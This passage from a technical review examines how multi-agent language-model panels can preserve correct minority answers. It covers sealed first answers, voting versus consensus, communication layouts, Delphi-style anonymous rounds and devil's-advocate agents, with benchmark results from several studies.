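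Two methods have every agent write an answer before any interaction. All-Agents Drafting adds this step before the discussion. In Collective Improvement, there is no speaking order, and each agent receives all the others' answers at the same time in each later round. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, the reported gains were 3.3 percentage points for All-Agents Drafting (4.5 by the paper's own averages) and 7.4 for Collective Improvement. The test used one benchmark of 330 questions, so the 3.3- and 7.4-point gains amount to about 11 and 24 questions.

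Independent drafting doesn't in itself prevent corrections, because agents can still read one another's answers afterwards. However, a later agent loses the chance to build on an earlier draft, which may matter more for long documents than for questions with one answer.

Kaesberg and colleagues also compared seven decision rules while keeping everything else the same. Under the three consensus rules, each agent said whether it agreed with the previous message, and the discussion ended when more than half, more than two thirds or all of the agents agreed. Under the four voting rules, agents discussed for three rounds and then voted on the proposed solutions. Depending on the rule, each agent cast one vote, ranked the solutions, divided up to 25 points among them, or approved as many as it liked.

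The table gives average scores for voting and consensus, along with the score for a single agent reasoning step by step. The voting average excludes approval voting, which often produced no decision. MuSR consists of murder mysteries, and SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension, including some questions that the text doesn't answer.

| Benchmark | 8B, one agent | 8B, voting | 8B, consensus | 70B, one agent | 70B, voting | 70B, consensus |
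|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

From the 8B results, Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks (the first three rows), where it led by 2.8 points on average, and voting for reasoning tasks, where it led by 13.2. The 13.2-point lead is not robust, because voting and consensus were almost level on StrategyQA and much of the MuSR gap arose from the 8B model failing to follow the prompt in the consensus condition. With the 70B model, consensus was slightly ahead on MuSR. Voting kept a large lead only on SQuAD, and a single agent beat both the voting and consensus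 averages on four of the six benchmarks.

A unanimity rule lets a single agent block a decision, so in theory it protects a correct minority better than any vote. But these agents seldom blocked decisions, and 59.5% of MMLU discussions under the rule ended in the first round. Approval voting failed for a similar reason. Agents approved so many solutions that 59% of MMLU discussions reached the five-round limit, after which the program used the first agent's solution. When agents agree too readily, the first to speak can therefore end up deciding the outcome.

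### Letting agents read only some of their peers

Once the first answers are sealed, a developer can still limit which agents read them. In the original shop case, where agents 1 and 2 were right, a full exchange shows each of them one answer that agrees with their own and three that disagree. If the agents sit in a ring and read only their two neighbours' answers, agents 1 and 2 each see one that agrees and one that disagrees, so they face less pressure. Agents 3 and 5 each read one right answer. Agent 4 reads only the wrong answer, "database", so the others can't correct it until a later round.

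However, how well this arrangement works depends on where the correct agents happen to be placed. If they were agents 1 and 3 instead of 1 and 2, neither would read the other's answer, and in the GPT-4o experiment, correct agents without allies abandoned their answers most often. Placement matters even more in a star, where everyone exchanges messages only with a central agent. With agent 1 in the centre, the certificate explanation reaches the whole panel at once. With agent 3 there, agents 1 and 2 read only a wrong answer, and agents 4 and 5 never see the right one unless agent 3 changes its answer.

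*Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared these two layouts using six agents built on three small models, over six rounds. Across GSM8K, MMLU and GPQA, the star averaged 58.0% and the ring 52.7%, using about the same resources. The star did better on GSM8K and MMLU, and the ring did better on GPQA. The comparison didn't include a full exchange among the same agents, so it doesn't show how many corrections either layout lost by restricting communication.

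### Filtering repeated answers

A developer can also let everyone read the same messages but remove some of them first. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, explain why repetition is a problem. In their model, an agent infers an underlying idea $\theta$, such as "the database failed", from the question $x$ and the $n$ responses $z_1, \dots, z_n$ of the previous round. The probability of its next response $z$ is

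$$P(z \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_n) \;\propto\; \sum_{\theta} P(z \mid \theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\,P(\theta) \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta)$$

The product at the end treats every response as separate evidence, so similar responses multiply one another's effect. Suppose an agent's own reading of the question makes "certificate" three times as likely as "database", and each response doubles the odds of the answer it supports. If the agent reads its own response for "certificate" and four for "database", the odds become 16 to 6 in favor of "database", a probability of 73%. If a filter keeps only one response for each answer, "certificate" stays at 75%.

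Estornell and Liu's diversity pruning keeps the set of responses that differ most from one another. Their quality pruning keeps the responses closest in meaning to the question. Both compare texts using sentence embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers. A third method, misconception refutation, prompts a model to list the errors in each response and correct them with as few changes as possible.

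In one test, models became more likely to repeat an answer as more of the 11 responses they read supported it. Cutting the 11 to five varied responses weakened this effect. But the filter works the same way whether or not the majority is right, so it also weakens the pressure on agents that should change their answers. When agents err independently, most lone dissenters are wrong, so hiding the count from them removes good evidence. Filtering out repetition makes most sense when the agents are copies whose agreement may reflect a single mistake.

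With six agents and ten rounds, the three methods together usually beat ordinary debate. For GPT-3.5, accuracy rose from 74% to 79% on MMLU and from 88% to 93% on arithmetic. Most of the arithmetic gain came from refutation, which reached 92% by itself. Diversity pruning alone lowered GPT-3.5's arithmetic accuracy to 85%, and it lowered the MMLU accuracy of six copies of Mistral 7B from 65% to 58%. Estornell and Liu didn't compare their methods with a vote on the first answers, and all the models they tested are now old.

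### Choosing who reads whom during the debate

A fixed layout can't adapt to where agents disagree. DEAR, the main method in *Group Perspective Matters*, updates the layout after every round. It uses sentence embeddings to measure the similarity between each pair of agents' conclusions and between their reasoning, then averages the two scores. A small trained network uses these averages to select which peers' responses each agent will read. A second network adjusts how random each agent's next response will be. Both networks are trained on questions with known answers, with a reward when the final answer is correct. The language models stay unchanged.

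One of the published debates shows how this can protect a correct minority. Three agents had to work out from a formula how many loops a physics diagram contained. Agent 1 correctly answered three, and the other two answered six. Both peers could read agent 1's responses, but agent 1 could read neither peer's. Agent 1 checked its reasoning and kept its answer, agent 3 found its own mistake, and agent 2 changed its answer to three a round later.

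Wu, Song and colleagues also measured how many corrections different methods lose, using three copies of Qwen3-8B with different personas. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of correct minority agents that switched to a wrong majority's answer, and the second is the percentage of wrong minority agents that switched to a correct majority's answer. CortexDebate uses the agents' confidence to limit which other agents each one reads. MAD-M² removes earlier messages according to how predictable their wording is to the model.

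| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | ARC-C | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 43.3 / 65.2 | 51.4 / 73.9 | 22.5 / 74.5 | 41.7 / 79.3 |
| CortexDebate | 19.2 / 69.7 | 23.3 / 59.6 | 16.7 / 83.3 | 20.8 / 68.3 |
| MAD-M² | 32.7 / 79.0 | 70.9 / 69.7 | 62.5 / 79.5 | 31.0 / 78.9 |
| DEAR | 12.5 / 84.2 | 18.3 / 82.5 | 14.2 / 94.5 | 18.3 / 86.7 |

Protecting minorities can lower accuracy. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, CortexDebate more than halved the share of correct minority agents that gave in, but it also prevented corrections, and accuracy fell from 76.3% to 69.3%. MAD-M², which keeps messages with predictable wording, made correct minorities give in more often on two of the four benchmarks, so predictable wording is a poor sign that a message is worth keeping. On all four benchmarks, DEAR made correct minorities give in less often and wrong answers get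 corrected more often.

Where accuracy was high, as on the science questions of ARC-C, these rates are probably based on few cases. They also don't measure how often a correct minority persuaded other agents, which it must do to win the vote.

Final accuracy includes that effect, and DEAR averaged 72.3% on four mathematics benchmarks and 73.7% on four sets of other questions, compared with 65.2% and 68.2% for a vote on the three agents' first answers. It also beat a vote over 16 answers while using fewer tokens. Some of the advantage may come from training, which the votes didn't have. On TruthfulQA with GPT-4o-mini, DEAR's accuracy was 83.5% after training the networks on similar questions and 76.0% after training them on mathematics, compared with 72.0% for ordinary debate. A developer without a good set of questions with known answers can therefore expect a smaller gain.

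### How many rounds to allow

The effects of restricting communication and limiting the number of rounds depend on each other. In a full exchange, every agent has read every first answer after one round, so further rounds mostly let agents react again to the same material. In a ring of five, an answer needs two rounds to reach everyone, and it reaches the more distant agents only if those in between adopt it or pass it on. Stopping a ring early therefore misses corrections that a full exchange might have made in the first round.

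The evidence favours few rounds for the standard panel. When Kaesberg and colleagues varied the number of rounds before the vote from one to ten on StrategyQA, accuracy tended to fall slightly with more rounds, although it jumped at the tenth. DEAR reached nearly its best accuracy within a few rounds, and in the physics example a majority already held the right answer after the first exchange.

Several rounds of debate may still be worthwhile with a good filter. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solo and Consistency*, found that existing debate methods failed to beat strong single agents and votes over repeated answers at the same cost. Their own method, which progressively prunes the debate over several rounds, did beat the votes. With any method, a developer who saves the sealed first answers and the votes after each round can see in which round a correct answer disappeared, and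 stop before that round.

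## Anonymous rounds and the Delphi method

Sealed first answers stay independent, but agents can correct one another only if they then read each other's answers. In the Delphi method, panel members exchange views anonymously and without open argument. They answer privately, read an unsigned summary of all the answers and the reasons for them, and then answer again.

The Delphi method comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that advised the US Air Force. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) presented it as a way to get the most reliable consensus from experts, using a series of questionnaires with controlled feedback between them. Their experts worked on a question about strategic bombing.

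### The procedure and the request for reasons

Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, lists three features of the method, each meant to counter a weakness of committees. Anonymity limits the influence of dominant members, who sway a group by talking the most, whether or not they are the most knowledgeable. Controlled feedback replaces open conversation with a summary, which cuts irrelevant and repetitive talk. A statistic, usually the median, serves as the group's answer, so members don't have to agree, and a spread of opinions in the last round is normal.

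In a typical Delphi study, panelists first estimate quantities, such as the year a technology will arrive. The organizers return the median and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the estimates, and invite revisions. In later rounds, anyone whose estimate lies far from the median has to justify it. The organizers summarize these justifications for the whole panel, ask for counterarguments, circulate those too, and collect new estimates.

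The request for justification is the step that most helps a correct minority. The organizers of a Delphi study ask outliers for their reasons and share those reasons with everyone, whereas a lone dissenter in an ordinary discussion has to speak up against a group that already agrees.

The Delphi procedure described in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) invites only the outliers to defend their answers or re-evaluate them. Agents that yield easily may well move towards the median, since that takes less work than defending a position. A developer can reduce this risk by asking for reasons along with the sealed first answers, before any agent knows that it is an outlier, and by asking the majority for its reasons too.

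Answers chosen from a few fixed options have no median, so the summary needs another form. In the online shop case, it could list the two possible causes in random order and give each distinct reason once. "Certificate" would appear with the server log and the error message beneath it, and "database" with the incident report. Three agents that rely on the same report would contribute one reason instead of three. If the agents are copies of one model, the program could also leave out how many of them gave each answer.

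### What studies of people found

The evidence on Delphi's accuracy is fairly favourable. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed the published experiments. Delphi groups were more accurate than a statistical combination of separate answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. They had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. These tallies don't show how large the gains were.

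The gains were small in RAND's experiments. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, tested students on almanac questions, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. Feedback improved the accuracy of the group's median more often than not. In one comparison, five-person groups answered some questions by anonymous questionnaire and others by structured discussion. The questionnaires did better on 13 questions and the discussions on 7, which isn't a statistically significant difference. Dalkey also describes a study by Robert Campbell in which students forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13, and groups free to work as they liked were more accurate on 2.

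It is less clear that the feedback causes the improvement. Dalkey's 1967 paper describes an earlier experiment in which 23 people answered twenty questions and revised their answers after feedback. A control group of 11 answered again without seeing any earlier answers, including their own. Their second answers were as accurate as those of the feedback group, and converged about as much on all but two questions. This is the human counterpart of the reflection-only control for language models, and the result was similar. Thinking again accounted for much of the apparent benefit of exchange.

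More rounds didn't help either. In the comparison of questionnaires with discussion, answers were more accurate in the second round than in the fourth. Dalkey couldn't tell whether the students were tired or had run out of useful information.

The main objection to Delphi is that panelists may move towards the median because it is the median, not because somebody gave them a better argument. Suppose five panelists estimate how many minutes an online shop was offline. They say 10, 12, 14, 20 and 40, and the correct answer is 40. If everyone moves halfway to the median, the estimates become 12, 13, 14, 17 and 27. The range has halved, so the panel looks much more certain, but the median is still 14. Moving everyone the same fraction of the way never changes the median. The median improves only if someone who said 14 or less finds a reason to go above 14.

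The data in Dalkey's 1969 report suggest that drift only partly explains how people revised their answers. The size of a revision depended on the answer's distance from the median, but also on its distance from the truth, which participants had not been told. However, those experiments mostly gave participants only medians and quartiles, so they largely tested the method without its request for reasons. Rowe and Wright likewise warn that laboratory versions differ from the original design, particularly in the panelists' expertise and the kind of feedback, and think that a Delphi study run as intended might do better. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974) was much harsher. It called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires.

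### Three things that anonymity can hide

A human Delphi panel hides both names and individual answers. In a panel of language models, the developer can choose what to hide, and each choice addresses a different problem.

When answers are unsigned, agents don't know which peer wrote which. This matters when agents have names, roles or reputations, but it hides little among copies of one model that already see one another as numbered opinions.

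Response anonymization hides which of the answers an agent reads is its own. The Delphi method never included this step because participants remember what they wrote. An agent has only the information in its prompt, so removing the label that marks its own answer is enough to hide it.

A secret ballot hides each agent's vote from the others. This reduces the pressure to conform that Bito and colleagues found in open ballots, but it can't restore an agent's earlier answer if the agent has privately come to accept the majority's view.

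### Removing the label from an agent's own answer

In a standard debate prompt, the agent's previous response appears under a line such as "This was your most recent opinion", followed by the opinions of "other agents". *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025; presented at the ACL conference in July 2026) replaced this format with a list of numbered opinions in random order. The agent still reads its earlier response in full but isn't told that it wrote it.

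To measure what the label does, they extended the model of belief from their earlier work on debate and voting. Instead of adding 1 to its counts for every answer it reads, an agent now adds a weight $w_{\text{own}}$ for its own answer and $w_{\text{peer}}$ for the peer's. When an agent disagrees with its one peer, the chance that it switches to the peer's answer minus the chance that it keeps its own is

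$$\text{gap} = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}} - \alpha_{\text{own}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{own}})}{S}$$

where $\alpha_{\text{peer}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{own}}$ are the agent's earlier counts for the two answers and $S$ is the total of all its counts after the update. The first bracket is the effect of belief, meaning how plausible the agent already found each answer. The second is the effect of the labels.

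Suppose an agent has counts of 3 for "certificate" and 2 for "database", and it has answered "certificate" while its peer has answered "database". If the agent gives its own answer a weight of 1 and its peer's a weight of 3, it switches with probability 5/9 and keeps its answer with probability 4/9. Belief contributes −0.11 to the difference of 0.11, and the labels contribute 0.22. Without labels, the agent has no basis for weighting the two answers differently. If each gets a weight of 2, the agent keeps "certificate", the answer it finds more plausible, with probability 5/9.

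If the total weight stays the same, the label effect is therefore the gap with labels minus the gap without them. Among identical agents, the gap without labels should average zero, because the answer an agent finds more plausible is equally likely to be its own or its peer's.

Choi and colleagues tested this with five small or mid-sized open models on four benchmarks, using five agents that each read one peer's response. The table shows the gap in the first round of debate on two of the benchmarks. A positive number means agents switched answers more often than they kept them.

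| Model | Medicine, labels | Medicine, no labels | GSM8K, labels | GSM8K, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.151 | −0.157 | 0.169 | 0.089 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.082 | −0.067 | −0.302 | −0.157 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.435 | 0.027 | 0.124 | −0.096 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.608 | 0.024 | 0.036 | −0.054 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.236 | 0.036 | 0.190 | 0.111 |

Qwen2.5-32B had the largest gap, on medical questions. With labels, it adopted its peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2%. Without labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%, so the gap fell from 0.608 to 0.024. The labels made agents favour the peer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and both exceptions involved Mistral-7B. The gap without labels wasn't always close to zero, for example with Llama on medical questions, so the model of belief is only an approximation.

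The label effect grew in the second round, which is a reason to remove the labels from the first exchange. The effect also appeared when copies of a model had different professional personas. Choi and colleagues didn't test panels of different models, where an agent might recognize its own response by its style.

### Fewer abandoned answers, but no rise in accuracy

A correct minority benefits when agents keep right answers more often than they keep wrong ones. With Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions, removing the labels lowered the subversion rate by 64.3% and the correction rate by 14.9%, both in relative terms. This is one of the paper's best cases, but the subversion rate also fell by more than the correction rate in most of the other combinations.

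Final accuracy nevertheless stayed about the same in all three models for which Choi and colleagues report it (the two Qwen models and GPT-OSS-20B). This may be partly because agents disagreed on few questions. Suppose 100 agents answer a question. Five are right and read a wrong peer, five are wrong and read a right peer, and the other 90 agree with their peers. With a subversion rate of 60% and a correction rate of 80%, the group loses three right answers and gains four. If removing the labels cuts the first rate by 64.3% and the second by 14.9%, the group loses about one and gains 3.4. Accuracy is then only 1.3 percentage points higher than with labels, a difference that could easily go undetected in a test of a few hundred questions.

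Choi and colleagues also prove that the martingale result holds whatever weights the agents use, so removing labels shouldn't be expected to raise accuracy. Response anonymization is therefore mainly a way to preserve disagreement, and its value depends on a later step that uses that disagreement.

It also doesn't protect an agent from being outnumbered. When every answer has the same weight $w$, an agent that faces $n_D$ peers who disagree and $n_A$ who agree still has a net weight of

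$$(n_D - n_A - 1)\,w$$

against its own answer. With one opponent and no ally, this is zero. For a lone agent on a panel of five, it is $3w$. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, the label effect was smaller with four opposing peers than with one, probably because the number of opponents mattered more.

These results need not conflict with Ni and Zou's finding that hiding an agent's first answer made three of four models yield more often. Ni and Zou removed the answer from the prompt, whereas response anonymization leaves it there without a label. In the model of belief, an agent gives its unlabelled earlier answer the same weight as a peer's, but gets no support from an earlier answer it can't see. The peers also differed, since Ni and Zou's agents faced three who agreed on a wrong answer. Neither experiment includes the other's condition, so a developer should keep the agent's earlier answer in the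 prompt and test the models in use with and without the label.

### Delphi panels of language models

Several groups have run Delphi studies with language models as the experts, and some use one model for the entire panel. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini in 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. In *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025), the agents that run the study and the agents that answer its questions share one model and differ only in their prompts and permitted actions.

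Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, show why roles alone may not provide much variety. They ran panels of five expert personas, with another agent summarizing the arguments without attribution. On questions about ransomware risk, personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round but by only 0.5 after feedback, so a single-model panel can lose most of its disagreement in one exchange. The same persona on GPT-5.1 and on Claude Opus 4.1 differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. This doesn't show that different models resist convergence, because each model had its own panel and neither panel saw the other's answers.

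The panels estimated some quantities very well. The two models' estimates of how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates. But those tests used only one round, so they are evidence of the models' judgment and can't show whether feedback between rounds helps.

A majority can lead a whole Delphi panel to misread a question, as happened with one about ransomware payments. The briefing gave the share of victims who pay (30%) and the average amount paid by those who do ($550,000). The question was about the amount, but its wording was ambiguous. In each model's panel, four of the five agents started from the product of the two numbers, and the panel's estimate was still far too low after the second round. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the agents' written reasons; the final statistic alone would not have revealed it. They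 then clarified the question and ran it again, which brought the GPT-5.1 panel's estimate within 6% of the human experts' median.

They recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and by disagreement between models, since feedback narrows the final spread. Similarly, among Dalkey's students in 1968, the group's average error rose in proportion to the spread of its first answers.

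Anonymous rounds can also reduce the range of ideas a group considers. In *Beyond Final Outcomes*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had five GPT-4o-mini agents discuss 40 short news items and counted the distinct claims they made. Free discussion produced an average of 13.5 claims. A version of Delphi with only its basic structure of pooled feedback produced 10.9. Adding the method's further rules, such as protecting minority views, raised the average to 14.9. For Policy Delphi, a variant designed to bring out opposing positions, adding the rules raised the average from 10.6 to 16.5.

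With the added rules, agents shared fewer of one another's claims, and under Delphi they preserved 63% of the original news content instead of 75%. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, and some of the extra claims may have been wrong. The result still suggests that developers can't rely on anonymity and repeated rounds to keep minority views in the discussion, and that they should ask for those views explicitly.

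### A policy panel in which three Delphi designs failed

On policy questions, a group may need to preserve disagreement because people with different values would choose differently. *Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, April 2026) simulated such a group with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Three agents each argued for one policy option. Seven evaluators, each told to judge by a particular value such as security, practicality or simplicity, then read the debate and ranked the options without seeing one another's rankings.

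Sela compared panels built entirely on Mistral-7B with panels that used a different model for each evaluator, in 60 runs on child welfare and 60 on housing. The study measured how concentrated the evaluators' first choices were, from 14.3% for a split of three, two and two to 100% for unanimity. Using different models lowered the concentration from 70.9% to 46.1% on child welfare and from 46.0% to 22.9% on housing. Public housing won 23 of the 25 housing runs with one model and 12 of the 35 with different models, where rent control won 15, deregulation won 3, and 5 were tied.

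Some of this disagreement didn't come from the assigned values. Three evaluators with the same value, security, behaved differently on different models, partly because one often drifted into arguing about performance. By Sela's measure, only about half of the expected conflicts between values had faithful reasoning on both sides. All the single-model panels used Mistral-7B, so some of the difference may be particular to that model. Neither question had a correct answer, so the study can't show whether more disagreement led to better choices.

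Before settling on this design, Sela tried three ways of letting the evaluators reconsider:

- Each evaluator read summaries of all the others' criticisms. Many then moved to whichever option nobody had criticized, typically one that no evaluator had originally supported.
- Each evaluator read criticism only from those whose values opposed its own. Even one relevant counterargument was enough to destabilize the models, and a second round made this worse.
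- Each evaluator reread its own reasoning and checked it against its assigned value. In ten test runs, not a single vote changed.

Sela concludes that models of this size either fully keep or fully abandon their position, without weighing an argument and rejecting it. The paper gives few numbers for the failed designs, so this is more an observation from development than a measured result. It is still a good reason to test whether agents can reject a bad argument before building a procedure that requires them to.

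The version Sela kept has no second round, although the paper calls it Delphi. Claude Sonnet 4 scored how well each evaluator's reasoning reflected its assigned value, without receiving the votes, and the scores became weights in the final count. The weights lowered concentration on child welfare from 46.1% to 40.8% but raised it on housing from 22.9% to 26.6%. On housing, the highest-scoring evaluators mostly favoured deregulation, so the weights strengthened that side. Weighting by the quality of reasoning can help or harm a minority, depending on which models hold its view. Sela recommends reporting the results with and without the weights.

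### When one member is a known expert

Hiding names also hides information about who is likely to be right. Suppose one agent on a panel of five, the expert, is right 90% of the time and the other four are right 60% of the time, independently, on questions with two options. When the expert disagrees with all four others, it is right 64% of the time. But if nobody knows which agent is the expert, a lone dissenter is right only 11% of the time, because it is usually one of the weaker agents. A reader who can't see the names should therefore side with the majority, even in cases where knowing the names would favor the expert.

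To test whether anonymity hides real expertise, Choi and colleagues gave one Qwen2.5-7B agent a doctor persona and another a general assistant persona. On medical questions, removing the identity labels reduced how often peers adopted each agent's answers by a third. But both personas scored about 80% on their own, so the doctor was no more expert than the assistant. Peers had also followed the assistant more often than the doctor when the labels were shown.

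Showing an agent's expert title can do harm when the agent isn't more accurate. Hu and Qu's models abandoned more right answers when a wrong one came from a supposed panel of experts. Human Delphi studies sometimes ask panelists to rate their own competence instead. Dalkey reported in 1967 that these ratings didn't significantly predict an individual's accuracy, but that subgroups chosen by them did slightly but consistently better than the whole panel. Such ratings are risky to use with language models without testing, because the models are confident in answers they have just adopted.

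In most cases the agents don't need to know who the expert is. The program that runs the rounds tracks who wrote each answer, so it can keep the discussion anonymous and still give extra weight to an agent with a proven record when it combines the answers. If the expert's advantage is a piece of evidence, such as the server log in the shop case, the other agents can check it without knowing who posted it. Naming the expert is most useful when its advantage is experience that the others can't check, and when tests on similar questions have shown that the advantage is real.

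## Devil's advocates and instructions to disagree

Anonymous rounds can protect only disagreement that already exists. If every agent gives the same first answer, or the only dissenter gives in at once, a developer may want to create opposition. The developer can appoint a devil's advocate, an agent told to argue against the leading answer regardless of its own view, or more simply, tell all the agents not to follow the majority. Both methods encourage opposition whether the majority is right or wrong, so either can do harm as well as good.

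### Assigned dissent in human groups

Management researchers have mostly tested two techniques. In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup attacks the group's favoured proposal. In dialectical inquiry, a subgroup builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the group debates the two plans.

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with ordinary consensus-seeking among 120 MBA students. Both techniques led to better recommendations than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their group's decision more readily. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups working on a loosely defined planning task and found instead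 that devil's advocacy produced the better assumptions but took longer.

*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) cites Charles Schwenk's 1990 review as evidence that assigned dissent improves group decisions. The paper adds that these techniques also structure the discussion, which may account for some of the benefit. Because planning tasks have no answer key, studies that use them can't measure how often a devil's advocate talks a group out of a right answer.

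The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether it matters that the advocate is only playing a part. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Each participant judged a compensation case and read arguments that seemed to come from three other people but that the researchers had written in advance. Two of the three favoured a low award, as the participant did. In the dissent conditions, the third argued for a high one. Some participants believed that this was the person's real opinion, and others that the experimenter had asked for it. The arguments were identical, so only the dissenter's apparent sincerity differed.

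In that first comparison, the devil's advocate mostly led people to think of further support for the view they already held. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then varied what participants knew about the advocate's real opinion. Some didn't know it, some knew that it matched the assigned position, and some knew that it didn't. People produced more and better solutions in response to authentic dissent, from a member who really believed the other answer, than in response to any of the three advocates. Even the advocate known to believe the assigned position was less effective, so assigning the position seems to weaken the effect of dissent.

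The arguments may also be weaker outside the laboratory. According to a research review in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), people struggle to argue for what they don't believe, so their objections can be superficial, and colleagues may dislike them for objecting. A language model doesn't worry about being disliked, and a developer can avoid telling the other agents that the dissent is assigned. No one has tested whether that restores the advantage of authentic dissent.

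### Groups that really disagree

Real disagreement also helped groups find a correct answer. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had 135 three-person groups choose among four job candidates. The task was a hidden profile with three equally attractive wrong candidates, so the researchers could create disagreement in groups where nobody favoured the right one.

Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began with different wrong preferences did significantly better, and groups in which one member already favoured the best candidate did better still. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed. The benefit of disagreement came mostly from more intensive discussion and partly from a less biased choice of what to discuss.

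Earlier experiments had given mixed results. In a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, 12% of the groups set up to disagree found the best option, compared with 24% of those set up to agree. In Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues' *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* (2001), groups of three chose among three candidates for a professorship. They chose the right one 50% of the time when each member favoured a different candidate, 5% when one member disagreed with the other two, and never when all three agreed. But when each member favoured a different candidate, one of them always favoured the right one, so disagreement alone may not explain the 50%.

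These findings suggest that even a mistaken dissenter can be useful when discussion brings out new facts. Agents on a panel that have all read the same prompt have no new facts to share, so the benefit depends on whether they recognize a good objection.

### When an advocate does more harm than good

Suppose a panel makes 100 split decisions between two options, and the majority is right in 75 of them. A devil's advocate persuades the panel to change its answer 20% of the time, whether or not the majority is right. This corrects 5 of the 25 wrong decisions but reverses 15 of the 75 right ones, so the panel gets 10 fewer right answers.

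The break-even condition has the same form as the one for individual agents' correction and subversion rates. If $m$ is the share of majorities that are right, $u$ the share of wrong majorities that the advocate overturns, and $v$ the share of right majorities that it overturns, the advocate helps only if $u/v$ is greater than $m/(1-m)$. In the example, where 75% of majorities are right, the advocate must overturn wrong majorities at three times the rate of right ones to break even. That base rate is realistic. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) finds that 39.1% of three-agent debates on six benchmarks ended in two-to-one splits, and that the minority was right in 25.5% of these.

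The more the agents agree, the harder this condition is to meet. The table is for five independent agents that each answer two-option questions correctly 70% of the time.

| Split | Majority right | Required ratio of successes, $u/v$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 70.0% | 2.3 |
| 4 to 1 | 92.7% | 12.7 |
| 5 to 0 | 98.6% | 69.2 |

Developers usually want a devil's advocate when agents agree too quickly, but that is when an advocate that can't tell right answers from wrong ones does the most harm. When Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, so an advocate would have to be 10 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one to avoid reducing accuracy. Shared errors lower this required ratio because they make unanimous answers less reliable. Having more than two options raises it, because a panel that abandons one wrong answer may adopt another.

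An advocate can meet the condition if its objections are easier to confirm when the majority is wrong. In the online shop case, an advocate that asks when the security certificate expired leads the panel to a log that settles the matter. An advocate that only writes a persuasive case for the certificate as the cause could write one for any other cause too. As described earlier, GPT-4o often adopted a wrong answer when it came with a plausible argument.

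### An agent that breaks premature agreement

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, built a devil's advocate for medical questions. They call it a catfish agent, after the story that a catfish in a tank keeps the sardines moving and alive. A moderator agent sorts each question by difficulty, and the catfish agent gets more freedom as the difficulty rises:

- On basic questions, the moderator answers alone and the catfish agent reviews its reasoning.
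- On intermediate questions, the moderator recruits a group of specialist agents. The catfish agent joins them with an assigned specialty and objects when it sees a weak justification or a missed diagnosis.
- On advanced questions, several teams work in turn, and the catfish agent chooses its own specialty and moves between them.

The devil's advocate adjusts its tone to how far the group has converged. It asks a reflective question when agreement is based on little evidence and challenges the group outright when agreement is fast and uncritical. The moderator makes the final decision.

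To isolate the agent's effect, Wang and colleagues removed parts of the design and tested GPT-4o on difficult questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The first column of results covers all the questions. The other two cover only those of intermediate difficulty, where a discussion counted as silent if no agent responded to the others' diagnoses.

| Catfish agent | Accuracy | Silent discussions | Right when agents responded |
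|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 21 of 34 | 5 of 13 |
| With the moderator only | 39% | 17 of 33 | 6 of 16 |
| In the team only | 44% | 10 of 30 | 10 of 20 |
| In both, neutral tone | 45% | 10 of 43 | 15 of 33 |
| In both, adjusted tone | 50% | 6 of 35 | 16 of 29 |

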